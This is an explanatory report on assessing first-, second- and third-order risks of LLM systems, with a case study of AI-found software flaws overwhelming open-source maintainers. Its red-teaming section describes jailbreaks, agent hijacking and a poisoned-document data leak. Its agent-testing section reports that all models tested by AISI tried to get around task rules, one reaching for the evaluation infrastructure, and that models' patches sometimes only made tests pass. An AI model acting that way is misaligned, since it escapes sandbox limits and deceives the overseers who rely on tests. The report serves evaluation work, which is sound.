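# How to evaluate the risks of large language model systems, including their second- and third-order effects

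## What is being assessed: systems, risks and orders of effect

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to what a user types. Companies build chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and software agents on these models. Evaluating the risks means finding out what harm these products could do, how likely it is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide whether to release, buy, restrict or withdraw a product. Most tests examine what the model writes, but much of the harm and much of the benefit come later, when people rely on the output and schools, firms and public bodies reorganize their work around it.

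Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, distinguish exploratory evaluation, such as open-ended probing of a system, from directed evaluation. In directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a target, such as a particular risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures it, and then judges the result against a standard such as "safe enough". Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation is never neutral, because measurement cannot determine that standard or which risks deserve a test.

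### The model and the system around it

An LLM system consists of a language model together with its instructions, filters, tools, data sources, interface and users. For a classroom chatbot, for example, the vendor writes standing instructions that pupils never see, adds filters that block some requests, may connect the model to a calculator or the school's textbooks, and designs a screen that makes some uses easier than others.

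That definition is wider than the usual ones. Weidinger and colleagues define an AI system as the trained model, any further training that adapts it to a purpose, and its input and output filters; such a system is ready to go into a product but is not yet one. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying degrees of autonomy. Neither definition lists users as part of the system.

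The reason for including them comes from safety engineering. Engineers who dealt with hazardous materials in tightly controlled plants used to examine each component for ways it could fail, and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that this method fails where people and software interact freely. Even if every part of the classroom chatbot works as intended, so that its answers are correct, its filter stops abuse and its interface is quick, the pupils may still learn less algebra.

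Two schools can buy products built on the same model, one instructed to give only hints and the other to answer in full, and testing the model alone will not reveal the difference. NIST also observes in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, that the organisation that develops a system often does not know how others will use it, while the organisation that deploys it may not notice that its own use carries risks the developer never considered.

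### Hazards and risks

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability or a tendency to flatter users. Risk takes in more. NIST defines it as a composite measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. (The agency is now revising the framework that contains this definition.)

If a chatbot gives pupils a full solution whenever they ask for one, that behaviour is a hazard. One school might allow the chatbot only in supervised lessons, while another makes it available every evening in the year before an important exam. The hazard is the same, but pupils at the second school are more likely to skip the work and would lose more by doing so. A test of the chatbot's answers would give the same result for both schools.

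The simplest way to combine the probability of an event with the size of the harm it would cause is to multiply them. If an event has probability *p* over a school year and would cause harm of size *s*, the expected harm is *p* × *s*. NIST does not require multiplication, which can give very different risks the same score. A one-in-ten chance of a harm of size 10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size 1,000 both have an expected harm of 1, but if the first harm is a run of poor test marks and the second is a pupil's serious injury, few head teachers would treat the two risks as interchangeable. NIST also leaves open how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the law, the setting and the organisation's aims.

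NIST also cautions that being unable to measure a risk well does not imply that the risk is small or large. It adds that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that appear in ordinary use, where the people harmed are not always the people using the system.

### First-, second- and third-order effects

A first-order effect is the system's immediate output or action. For example, a fourteen-year-old pastes an algebra problem into the classroom chatbot, and the chatbot returns a complete and correct solution.

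A second-order effect is a resulting consequence for the people and organisations that use the system or come into contact with it. Over a term, for example, the pupils stop attempting problems before they ask the system. Because the homework they hand in is now well finished, their teacher can no longer see who needs help.

A third-order effect is a broader change in markets, institutions or norms that follows from many second-order effects. For example, when homework in enough classrooms no longer shows what pupils can do, schools shift marks from homework to supervised examinations. Such a change may in turn affect the earlier ones, since pupils have even less reason to do homework themselves when it no longer counts.

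This report uses the definitions in a footnote to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that argues for new ways of evaluating AI in use. First-order effects are immediate system outputs, second-order effects are longer-term impacts that may follow from deployment, and third-order effects are broader changes that may result from AI's role in society. Elsewhere, the paper uses "second-order" for any long-term consequence, including social and economic upheaval. The footnote's distinction between second- and third-order effects is more useful, because a change in one classroom and a change in a national examination system require quite different evidence.

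The word "longer-term" is misleading because it refers to time, whereas this report orders effects by the number of causal steps. If pupils give up on algebra in their first week with a chatbot, that is a second-order effect, even though it happens quickly. A dangerous answer from the chatbot is a first-order effect even if the chatbot has been in service for three years before giving one.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) draw the lines differently in *CIRCLE*, which sets out a six-stage evaluation procedure. They count changes in daily workflows, job roles and team decisions as secondary effects, which build up over longer periods into tertiary effects on productivity, profitability and return on investment. If orders are counted by causal steps, one school's return on its chatbot licence is second-order however long it takes, because it falls on an organisation that uses the system.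 Readers of both papers therefore have to check what "tertiary" covers in each, even though the papers share a first author.

People have linked heavy reliance on chatbots to psychological harms, including so-called "AI psychosis". The CIRCLE paper attributes these harms to patterns of interaction that accumulate over time, rather than to any single output. A second-order harm can thus arise from a long series of replies that would each pass inspection, much as the pupils' lost practice arises from correct solutions.

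Effects of every order can be good or bad, and a good effect can lead to a bad one, or the reverse. A correct solution is a good first-order effect. It may lead one pupil to stop trying and help another, who has nobody to ask at home, finish an exercise she was stuck on. Supervised examinations might make pupils more anxious, give a fairer picture of what they know, or do both. NIST likewise allows for consequences that are positive, negative or mixed. Assessors who count only the harms cannot tell whether a school would be better off without the chatbot.

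### Which methods reach which order

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues match four families of evaluation to the orders of effect each can assess. They also note whether each takes place entirely on a computer (*in silico*), in a laboratory experiment (*in vitro*) or where people really use the system (*in situ*).

| Approach | Orders it reaches | Where it takes place | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
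| Benchmarking (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) | First | On a computer | How often is the answer accurate or relevant? How fast does the system run? |
| Testing and evaluation | First and second | On a computer, in the laboratory, in use | Do summaries help the people who read them? Should an organisation expect productivity gains, and where? |
| Verification and validation (checks against a specification or a claim) | First and second | On a computer, in the laboratory, in use | Does the system sort material as the vendor promised? Does its video match what users asked for? |
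| Programme evaluation (study of whether an intervention achieves its aims) | Second and third | In the laboratory, in use | Do AI assistants make work better? How will productivity gains change kinds of employment over time? |

No row in the table covers all three orders of effect. Benchmarking covers only first-order effects because it scores outputs and leaves out what people do with them. Programme evaluation reaches furthest, but it can show that pupils learned less without showing which feature of the chatbot was responsible. To connect a feature of the system to a change in schools, an assessor needs to apply at least two of these approaches to the same thing.

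The mapping is based on judgement in a position paper, not on an experiment, and one row seems to overstate what its method can assess. Verification and validation is said to reach second-order effects, but both sample questions concern what the system produces, so they show little of that reach. Whether a check against a specification gets beyond outputs presumably depends on the specification. It would if the specification were "pupils can solve quadratic equations without the chatbot after one term" rather than "solves quadratic equations correctly".

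### Where the idea comes from

Concern about later consequences is much older than language models. In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a grant to study what space exploration might do to American life, explicitly including unintended consequences. According to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*, the project looked for ways to anticipate, detect and measure these "secondary effects". One volume compared the space programme with the railways. Another, edited by Raymond Bauer, proposed social indicators, figures that would track how well a society is doing, as economic indicators track how much it produces. In 1969 Bauer published *Second-Order Consequences: A Methodological Essay on the Impact of Technology*, written with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp.

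Technology assessment became a field of its own in those years. The definition that lasted came from Joseph Coates in 1976. As quoted in IAIA's *Technology Assessment*, a page from the International Association for Impact Assessment, it describes the field as policy studies of what a technology may do to society, with emphasis on consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". Those three words mean different things, and only "indirect" concerns causal steps. If a school buys a tutoring chatbot so that pupils will learn, and they do learn, the effect is indirect and perhaps delayed, but intended.

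In *Technology assessment*, Porter recalls Coates's half-joking retrospective chains of effects for the automobile and the refrigerator, both of which reach divorce as a sixth-order consequence. Anyone can lengthen such a chain by splitting one link into two, and each new link is another guess. The three orders used here are therefore broad, and the third covers everything beyond the individual user or organisation. Stopping at first-order effects is probably a more common mistake than extending the chain too far. An early US National Academies report on technology assessment identifies the difficulty of getting past first-order extrapolations as a limit on such work, particularly when a technology looks like a small advance on what came before. A new version of a chatbot often looks like a small advance.

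Environmental law turned the same idea into rules. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) sets out the definitions that the Council, a White House body, adopted in 1978. Direct effects happen at the same time and place as the project. Indirect effects come later or farther away but are still "reasonably foreseeable". Cumulative impacts are what a project adds to the effects of everything else that people have done or will foreseeably do, and they can be individually minor but collectively significant. The Council's example of a project with mixed effects is a large solar plant. Building it directly damages land, but its electricity indirectly reduces air pollution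 for decades.

The cumulative category does not match any of the three orders exactly, but many third-order effects come about cumulatively. For example, a homework chatbot in one school would not change national examinations, but its use in several thousand schools might.

How far down the causal chain an agency must look has been disputed ever since. In 2020 the Council dropped the categories, required a "reasonably close causal relationship" and told agencies generally to leave out effects at the end of a lengthy causal chain. Supporters said this spared agencies speculative analysis, cost and delay. Critics answered that greenhouse gases do their damage far away and long afterwards. The Council restored the categories in 2022 and kept foreseeability as the limit. It later removed all of its regulations under the Act, reasoning that it had no authority to bind other agencies once the president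 had revoked the order behind them (Federal Register, 2026). That finding did not concern the merits of the distinction. The Act still stands, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The Environmental Protection Agency has proposed to leave out remote effects and long causal chains again, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts*.

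For LLM systems, it seems better to stop tracing effects when they are no longer foreseeable than after a fixed number of steps. The path from a homework chatbot to supervised examinations has several steps, so a fixed limit could have excluded that effect even though many teachers could have predicted it.

Weidinger and colleagues applied this line of thought to generative AI by dividing evaluation into three layers, according to what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers people at the point of use, and the systemic impact layer covers the society, economy and natural environment around them. For misinformation, evaluators at the capability layer test whether the system tends to produce false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on the reader, the setting and how clearly the product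 labels synthetic content. Damage to public trust also depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions.

The layers, which describe where an evaluator looks, correspond roughly to the three orders, which describe what happens. The boundaries between layers are gradual. For example, an attempt to make a chatbot misbehave tests its capability, but it also tests human interaction if the evaluator records how much trouble the attacker had. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. The layers also include some harms that are hard to assign to an order, because orders are counted from the system's output. The water that a data centre uses for cooling is a systemic impact, for example, but its effect on the river does not depend on a user acting on the output. An assessor has to list such harms separately.

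The same group collected the safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI up to October 2023. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6 percent assessed the capability layer, 9.1 percent human interaction and 5.3 percent systemic impact. The count is three years old and covers images and audio as well as text.

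## Mapping the consequences before testing

Most ready-made tests measure only first-order effects, so an assessor should map the consequences before choosing a test. This means working out what could happen, to whom, and how the system could cause it. The finished map is a set of causal chains, each leading from a feature of the system to a harm or benefit, with something observable at as many steps as possible.

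### The boundary, the people and the comparison

The assessor first has to define what is being assessed. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, whose designers use it to describe the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or a storm. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, so each intended use needs its own assessment. For the classroom chatbot, "education" would be too wide a domain, but "algebra homework, for pupils aged 13 to 15, at home in the evening" is narrow enough.

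A narrow boundary can also hide risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular setting, on these grounds. Assessors may choose a convenient setting that is narrower than the one in which people will use the system, and so leave some risks out of the assessment. For example, pupils will ask a homework chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, even if the licence permits only homework questions. An assessor can keep the narrow boundary but should list the foreseeable uses outside it.

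The next step is to list the people the system affects. Khlaaf's version of the operational design domain covers end users, people whose data the system uses, people who are the subject of its output, and the people who are supposed to check it. For the chatbot, those affected without using it include pupils with no internet connection at home, whose honest homework now looks poor beside their classmates', and the teacher who marks both. Schwartz and colleagues recommend deliberately recruiting non-users for trials and giving their answers extra weight in the analysis. Otherwise, the evidence comes mostly from people who liked the product enough to adopt it.

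The third step is to state the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system. Before the chatbot, some pupils copied from friends, some searched the web and some gave up. If the school rejects this product, many pupils will presumably use a free chatbot on their phones. A head teacher deciding whether to buy may therefore need to compare the product with the free chatbot, and it could be the better option even if pupils learn less with it than they did five years ago. A ministry considering a ban on homework chatbots would need a different comparison. The assessor should record the chosen comparison before any results arrive, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever one makes the product look best.

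### From a worry to something observable

Teachers may worry about pupils "leaning on" a chatbot, but that phrase is too vague to measure. Evaluators first have to turn the worry into a construct, a concept defined closely enough that people can observe signs of it. CIRCLE, a procedure that Schwartz and colleagues propose, is organised around this step. Each of its six stages produces a document that the next stage uses, and their paper follows one concern, over-reliance on a classroom chatbot, through all of them.

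| Stage | What evaluators do | The over-reliance example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask people in the setting what they expect and fear, then write a context brief | School leaders, teachers and communities worry that teachers and pupils will defer to the chatbot's judgement |
| Identify | Make the construct specific and plan how to observe it | The plan looks for changes in how people review content and for decisions they hand over |
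| Represent | Run trials with varied participants, with automated tests alongside | Teachers from different schools, with different seniority and experience of AI, use the chatbot |
| Compare | Score the behaviour and connect it to the construct | Evaluators record how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes |
| Learn | Discuss the findings with the people concerned and report them in plain language | Teachers use the results to decide what to do differently |
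| Extend | Monitor the system in use and revise the earlier stages | Monitoring covers the district, the school, the classroom and the individual |

The sign in the fourth row shows why measuring a construct takes care. A teacher who rarely checks quizzes may be relying on the chatbot too much, or may have learned, correctly, that its quizzes are good, and the frequency of checking doesn't show which. An assessor could instead give teachers a quiz that omits a required topic and see who notices, without giving the quiz to any students. CIRCLE calls this a proxy scenario, which stands in for the real situation under safer or more convenient conditions.

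Schwartz and colleagues concede that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. They suggest shared libraries of constructs, so that a school worried about over-reliance could build on the work of an earlier one. Their classroom example illustrates how the stages fit together, but because it is not a completed trial, it does not show that they catch harms other methods miss.

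### Working forwards and backwards

CIRCLE starts from what people near the system already care about. These people may overlook some harms, particularly harms to strangers. Schwartz and colleagues suggest having a language model read curricula and policies to find points that people missed. Wisakanto and colleagues instead start from the system itself.

The system's aspects fall into three groups. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as biochemistry. Affordances are the inputs and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. A fourth category, impact domains, covers where harm ends up, from a person's body to a country's institutions. Assessors take each aspect in turn and ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They also ask what could go wrong because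 the system does something well or because it does something badly. The pupils' lost algebra practice, for example, comes from something the chatbot does well.

A complete pathway in this scheme has six elements. In one of the paper's examples, a system can add outside documents to the store it consults when answering (the source aspect), so an attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions (the first hazard). The system stores the document (an intermediate step) and later retrieves it during a routine query (propagation). It then forwards confidential data to an outsider (the last hazard before harm), and someone loses their privacy (the impact domain).

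Assessors can work forwards from an aspect of the system and ask what it could lead to, which can reveal harms with no precedent. They can also start with a harm, such as mass manipulation of a population, and work backwards to what would have to be true for it to happen. Working backwards keeps the exercise tied to harms that people recognise. It also exposes gaps in the forward work, such as a known harm that no forward chain leads to.

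A harm can grow or spread between the steps of a pathway, through mechanisms that Wisakanto and colleagues call propagation operators. In their medical example, a diagnostic system is biased against some group of patients (skew). Small harms add up as doctors use it on more people (accrual). Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group fares badly there too (correlation). Medical practice then adapts to depend on the systems (entrainment), and the damage becomes visible in the health of whole populations. Assessors can also use the list to find new pathways. For example, an assessor might start with a chain in which students who use a chatbot miss algebra practice, and the loss accrues over a year. Applying correlation to the same chatbot gives another chain, in which every school's quizzes omit the same topic because every vendor uses the same model.

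The evidence for the societal steps is usually structured expert judgement, and putting numbers on those steps is a separate task. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer breadth to precision because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. When they published, their spreadsheet tool was an early version in its first user tests. An important open question is whether two teams using it on the same system would draw similar maps.

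### Fault trees, event trees and STPA

Engineers have long-established diagrams for this kind of reasoning. Suppose a class sits a chatbot-written quiz that omits a required topic, and nobody notices.

A fault tree puts that outcome at the top and works down through its causes. The chatbot must omit the topic, and the teacher must also fail to catch the omission. The teacher might miss it for any one of several reasons: having no time, trusting the chatbot or not knowing that the topic was compulsory. An event tree works forward from the omission, branching wherever events could go either way. The first branch is whether the teacher catches the omission. If the teacher misses it, the second is whether the pupils' later work reveals the gap. One of the three resulting paths ends with pupils who never learn the topic.

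System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, starts with the losses that people want to avoid, then maps who controls what and what feedback they get. In a school where a chatbot writes quizzes, the head teacher sets rules for the teacher, the teacher instructs the chatbot and approves its quizzes, and the pupils' scores come back to the teacher. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow from omitting it, taking it, mistiming it or continuing it for the wrong length of time. Approving a quiz is unsafe if the teacher does not know what it leaves out. The scores do not show this, because pupils can get full marks without knowing the omitted material.

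Khlaaf objects to using fault trees, and the related practice of listing the ways each part can fail, on AI systems. Both suit hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, meaning that their cause lies in the design and persists until someone changes the design. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Like Leveson, Khlaaf holds that examining the parts misses the behaviour of the whole, and names STPA as one way to study that behaviour.

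Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They write that fault trees built from component failures can be inadequate for AI, because an AI system can create paths to failure that are not in the diagram. They still use fault trees, but each node is a step in a causal story, such as a laboratory skipping a safety review, and its estimate is a broad range with written reasons instead of a measured failure rate.

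The adapted version escapes the objection about random failures. It seems less successful against the objection about whole systems, because a tree contains only the branches somebody thought of and shows causes flowing in only one direction. In the quiz example, the two causes that must coincide are not independent. A teacher whose chatbot has been right for months has good reason to stop checking, so a more accurate chatbot can make any omission that does occur more likely to go unnoticed. STPA's feedback loops can represent this dependence, although STPA does not by itself rank scenarios by likelihood. Trees are adequate for short chains of distinct events, but when people adapt to the system, as they do in most second-order effects, it is better to draw the control loops first.

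### A worked map: AI that finds software flaws

Attackers break into computers by exploiting flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw traditionally reports it privately to the people who maintain the code, and keeps it secret until they release a fix. Much widely used software is open-source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and often only a few people maintain it. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models so they can find flaws before attackers do.

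For this map, the system is the Claude models, the outside firms that review their findings, and the procedure for reporting those findings. The use is finding flaws in open-source code. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own products and fix what they find without announcing it, so outsiders cannot measure that work. The people affected include attackers, everyone who runs the software, and maintainers, who receive reports whether or not they use AI. In the counterfactual, other people search the same code with other AI tools.

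| Link in the chain | Order | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds real flaws | First | Share of findings that reviewers confirm |
| Maintainers receive more reports than they can handle | Second | Reports per week, time to first reply, reports still open |
| Users remain exposed to flaws that someone has found and nobody has fixed | Second | Time from report to installed fix |
| Many projects change how they receive and publish reports | Third | Number of projects with new rules |
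| Attackers and defenders redirect money and effort | Third | Time from published fix to first attack; spending on finding and on fixing |

The evidence for the first link is strong. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Anthropic's dashboard of its own findings (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent of those as real. That rate may not hold for the five-sixths that nobody had reviewed, and it includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers will probably never fix.

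The backlog appears at the second link in the chain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, analyzes the public ledger in which Anthropic registers its findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 193 had yet to be reported, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Between early September and early November, the number of findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

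The share of flaws fixed depends on the definition of "fixed". Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a fix, nearly three times the number in the ledger's "fixed" category. By that count, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, compared with about one in 23 by VulnCheck's count. Neither measure shows whether users have installed the fixes. Not all of the 4,866 reported flaws are confirmed, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without the outside review, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Some of the other reports are recent, and patches take time. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its analysis with an advertisement for its products. The ledger therefore shows that reports are arriving faster than fixes, but it is a poor measure of how overloaded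 maintainers are.

Maintainers' own accounts fill part of that gap. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that transfers data over networks. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the project received three or four security reports a week in September 2025, and that one of the seven people on its security team usually replied within an hour. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that about ten reports a day arrived over one weekend in October 2026 and the days after it, and that sorting them took most of his week. That is roughly twenty times the earlier rate, although it compares a peak with an average. Many of the reports were wrong or trivial. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that curl has published, the team rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine.

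The flood of reports would plainly continue without Glasswing. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 flaws that received a public identifier, known as a CVE number, in the year to early November, or about 0.5 percent. Anthropic's true contribution is larger, since many of its reports are still private, but more than a fifth of the ledger consists of duplicates, flaws that somebody else had also found. An assessor asking whether Anthropic should continue needs to know the effect of this one programme, while a government asking how to support maintainers needs to know the far greater effect of all such tools together.

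If AI could also write the fixes, the chain might stop at the second link. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in mid-2026 in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, where they had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws under varied instructions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. They often blocked only some routes of attack, or added a check that made the tests pass but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases cannot represent ordinary flaws, and stronger models have appeared since, so the ability of AI to write fixes needs retesting with each new generation.

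Disclosure practice, the third link, has begun to change. Since October 26, 2026, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it keeps only serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. The project hopes that outsiders will help assess them, and it accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. It cannot simply ignore minor reports, because if it refuses to give a real flaw a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue one. A new rule at one project is a second-order effect. It becomes third-order if many projects follow, and Stenberg expects that few could withstand such a volume of reports for long. Anthropic has also changed its practice by offering a free scanning service that projects can join and sending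 nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

The evidence on spending is thinner. *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Anthropic pledged $100 million in model use and $4 million in donations for open-source security at Glasswing's launch. The credits may pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them, but they buy model time, and curl is limited by the attention of seven people. Attackers do not publish budgets, so an assessor has to infer their priorities from what they do. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google researchers attribute the rise in attacks during 2026 mainly to the faster use of known flaws. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix to learn what the fix repaired. If so, every published fix can show attackers a flaw to exploit until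 users install it.

Several facts weaken this chain of consequences. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that organisations recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. A likely reason, according to Stenberg, is that many AI-found flaws depend on combinations of settings that nobody would use in practice.

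A steady percentage offers limited reassurance, however, because the number of exploited flaws still doubles if the total doubles. Exploitation has grown, though more slowly than discovery. Google's narrower count rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, about two-thirds more per month. The percentage itself is also doubtful. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, does not calculate the share of recorded flaws that are exploited, because the number of records grew partly when more organisations gained the right to issue identifiers. AI-discovered flaws are also more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, according to the Google analysis that Kovacs (2026) describes in *Google*.

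### Where to stop

Any of these branches could continue. Overworked maintainers might quit, companies might abandon open-source code, or insurers might raise premiums. Evaluators can use three tests to decide which branches deserve further work.

A consequence is plausible if it has a mechanism and there is some sign that the mechanism is operating. The loss of maintainers meets this test, since Stenberg describes curl's key people as strained and overloaded, and departures are easy to count. An effect on insurance premiums has a conceivable mechanism but little other support so far, so the assessor can note that branch without pursuing it. A very severe harm should stay on the map on weaker evidence than a mild one, because the first facts about it might arrive too late to be useful.

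Size means the total harm at the end of the chain, across everyone it reaches. Judging each event separately would miss the curl case, in which no single report is a burden but a few hundred change how the project works. Severity scores for individual flaws mislead in a similar way. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether their own machines are exposed and what a break-in would cost the business.

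The last test of a branch is whether knowing the answer would change a decision. The assessor imagines the best and worst plausible results and asks whether the person who commissioned the work would act differently depending on which was true. Anthropic can choose how many unreviewed reports to send, so maintainers' capacity is worth measuring for Anthropic. Global spending on cyber-defence would not affect that choice, but it might affect a finance ministry's decisions, so that branch may belong in an assessment written for the ministry.

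These tests require judgement, which is easier to exercise honestly before the budget runs out. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose the depth of the analysis at the start, from a quick pass over broad groups of aspects to a detailed study of interactions, depending on the time and expertise available. Within each aspect, assessors then start with the pathways that look most severe. They should keep any branch they drop in the record, with the reason for dropping it and the observation that would lead them to reopen it. For curl's minor flaws, that observation would be the first attack that exploits a publicly reported flaw before it is fixed.

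## Testing the model and the assembled system

Every chain of effects on an assessor's map begins with something the system does, such as solving an algebra problem or finding a software flaw. Evaluators test this first step with benchmarks, red teaming and agent tasks. Many of these tests examine the model alone or with a few tools, but people use it inside a larger product, so the assessor also has to check whether the results hold there.

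### Benchmarks

To run a benchmark, the evaluator sends each task, known as an item, to the model in a set format, and a program scores the reply. The program checks multiple-choice answers against an answer key. Another language model often grades explanations and essays, following a rubric that describes what a reply must contain to earn each mark. The result is usually the percentage of items the model got right.

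Some benchmarks target a single hazard. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from a partnership with NIST's AI centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Models are easy to compare when they are all given the same test items. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

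A benchmark score supports only a fairly narrow claim. Anthropic's figure for CyberGym, the benchmark of software flaws mentioned earlier, means that models solved over 85 percent of its tasks under the settings the evaluators chose. The models might not find 85 percent of the flaws in a hospital's software, because those flaws may be of different kinds. To claim that they would, an assessor would need evidence that the benchmark's tasks resemble the hospital's code.

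High scores on tests of hazardous knowledge are more conclusive than low scores. A model that correctly answers difficult questions about toxic chemicals very probably has the knowledge, but if it answers badly, it may lack the knowledge or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They start with a target, such as getting the classroom chatbot to write abuse about a named pupil, and try one approach after another. Evaluators record whether each attempt worked and how much time and skill it took, which gives them a list of working attacks and a rough idea of how hard each would be for an attacker.

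AISI's red teams look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

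The longer search is an improvement, but it does not make a breach 40 times less likely, because others may be able to copy a jailbreak in seconds once an expert has spent several hours finding it. The protection from the extra hours depends on whether attackers share their methods and how soon the developer blocks those methods.

One working attack is enough to show that a system can fail, but testers who find none have shown only that they could not break it in the time they had. Old attacks are also less useful as a test once developers have defended against them. NIST's AI centre ran experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. It concluded that evaluations need to adapt to each new system, because defences against known attacks may not stop new ones.

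### Agent tasks

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run code or search the web, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. In an agent test, the evaluator gives it a goal, a set of tools and a sandbox (a computer environment cut off from other systems). A program usually scores the final state, for example by checking whether a customer received the right refund. The evaluator gets a success rate and a transcript of everything the agent did.

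In AISI's cyber tests, agents have to find hidden strings of text, called flags, by breaking into simulated computer systems. Each task has rules and an intended route to the solution. In results published in July 2026, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI examined tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used an automated monitor to find these attempts and treats its counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some.

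One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The run would count as an ordinary failure in a pass rate, but it was probably the most informative run for a risk assessor.

Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that ran 14 models five times on each task. An agent with a 70 percent success rate might fail at the same 30 percent of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably. Repeated runs can distinguish the two, because an agent with fixed failures will succeed in all five runs on 70 percent of tasks, while one with an independent 70 percent chance of success in each run will do so on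 only about 17 percent (0.7⁵). An office could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability combined consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own failures. Agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that stopped responding, but failed when someone reworded the request. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they cover few benchmarks, and stronger models have appeared since. Whether or not the trend has continued, a single run of each task cannot show whether an agent is consistent.

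### How scores go wrong

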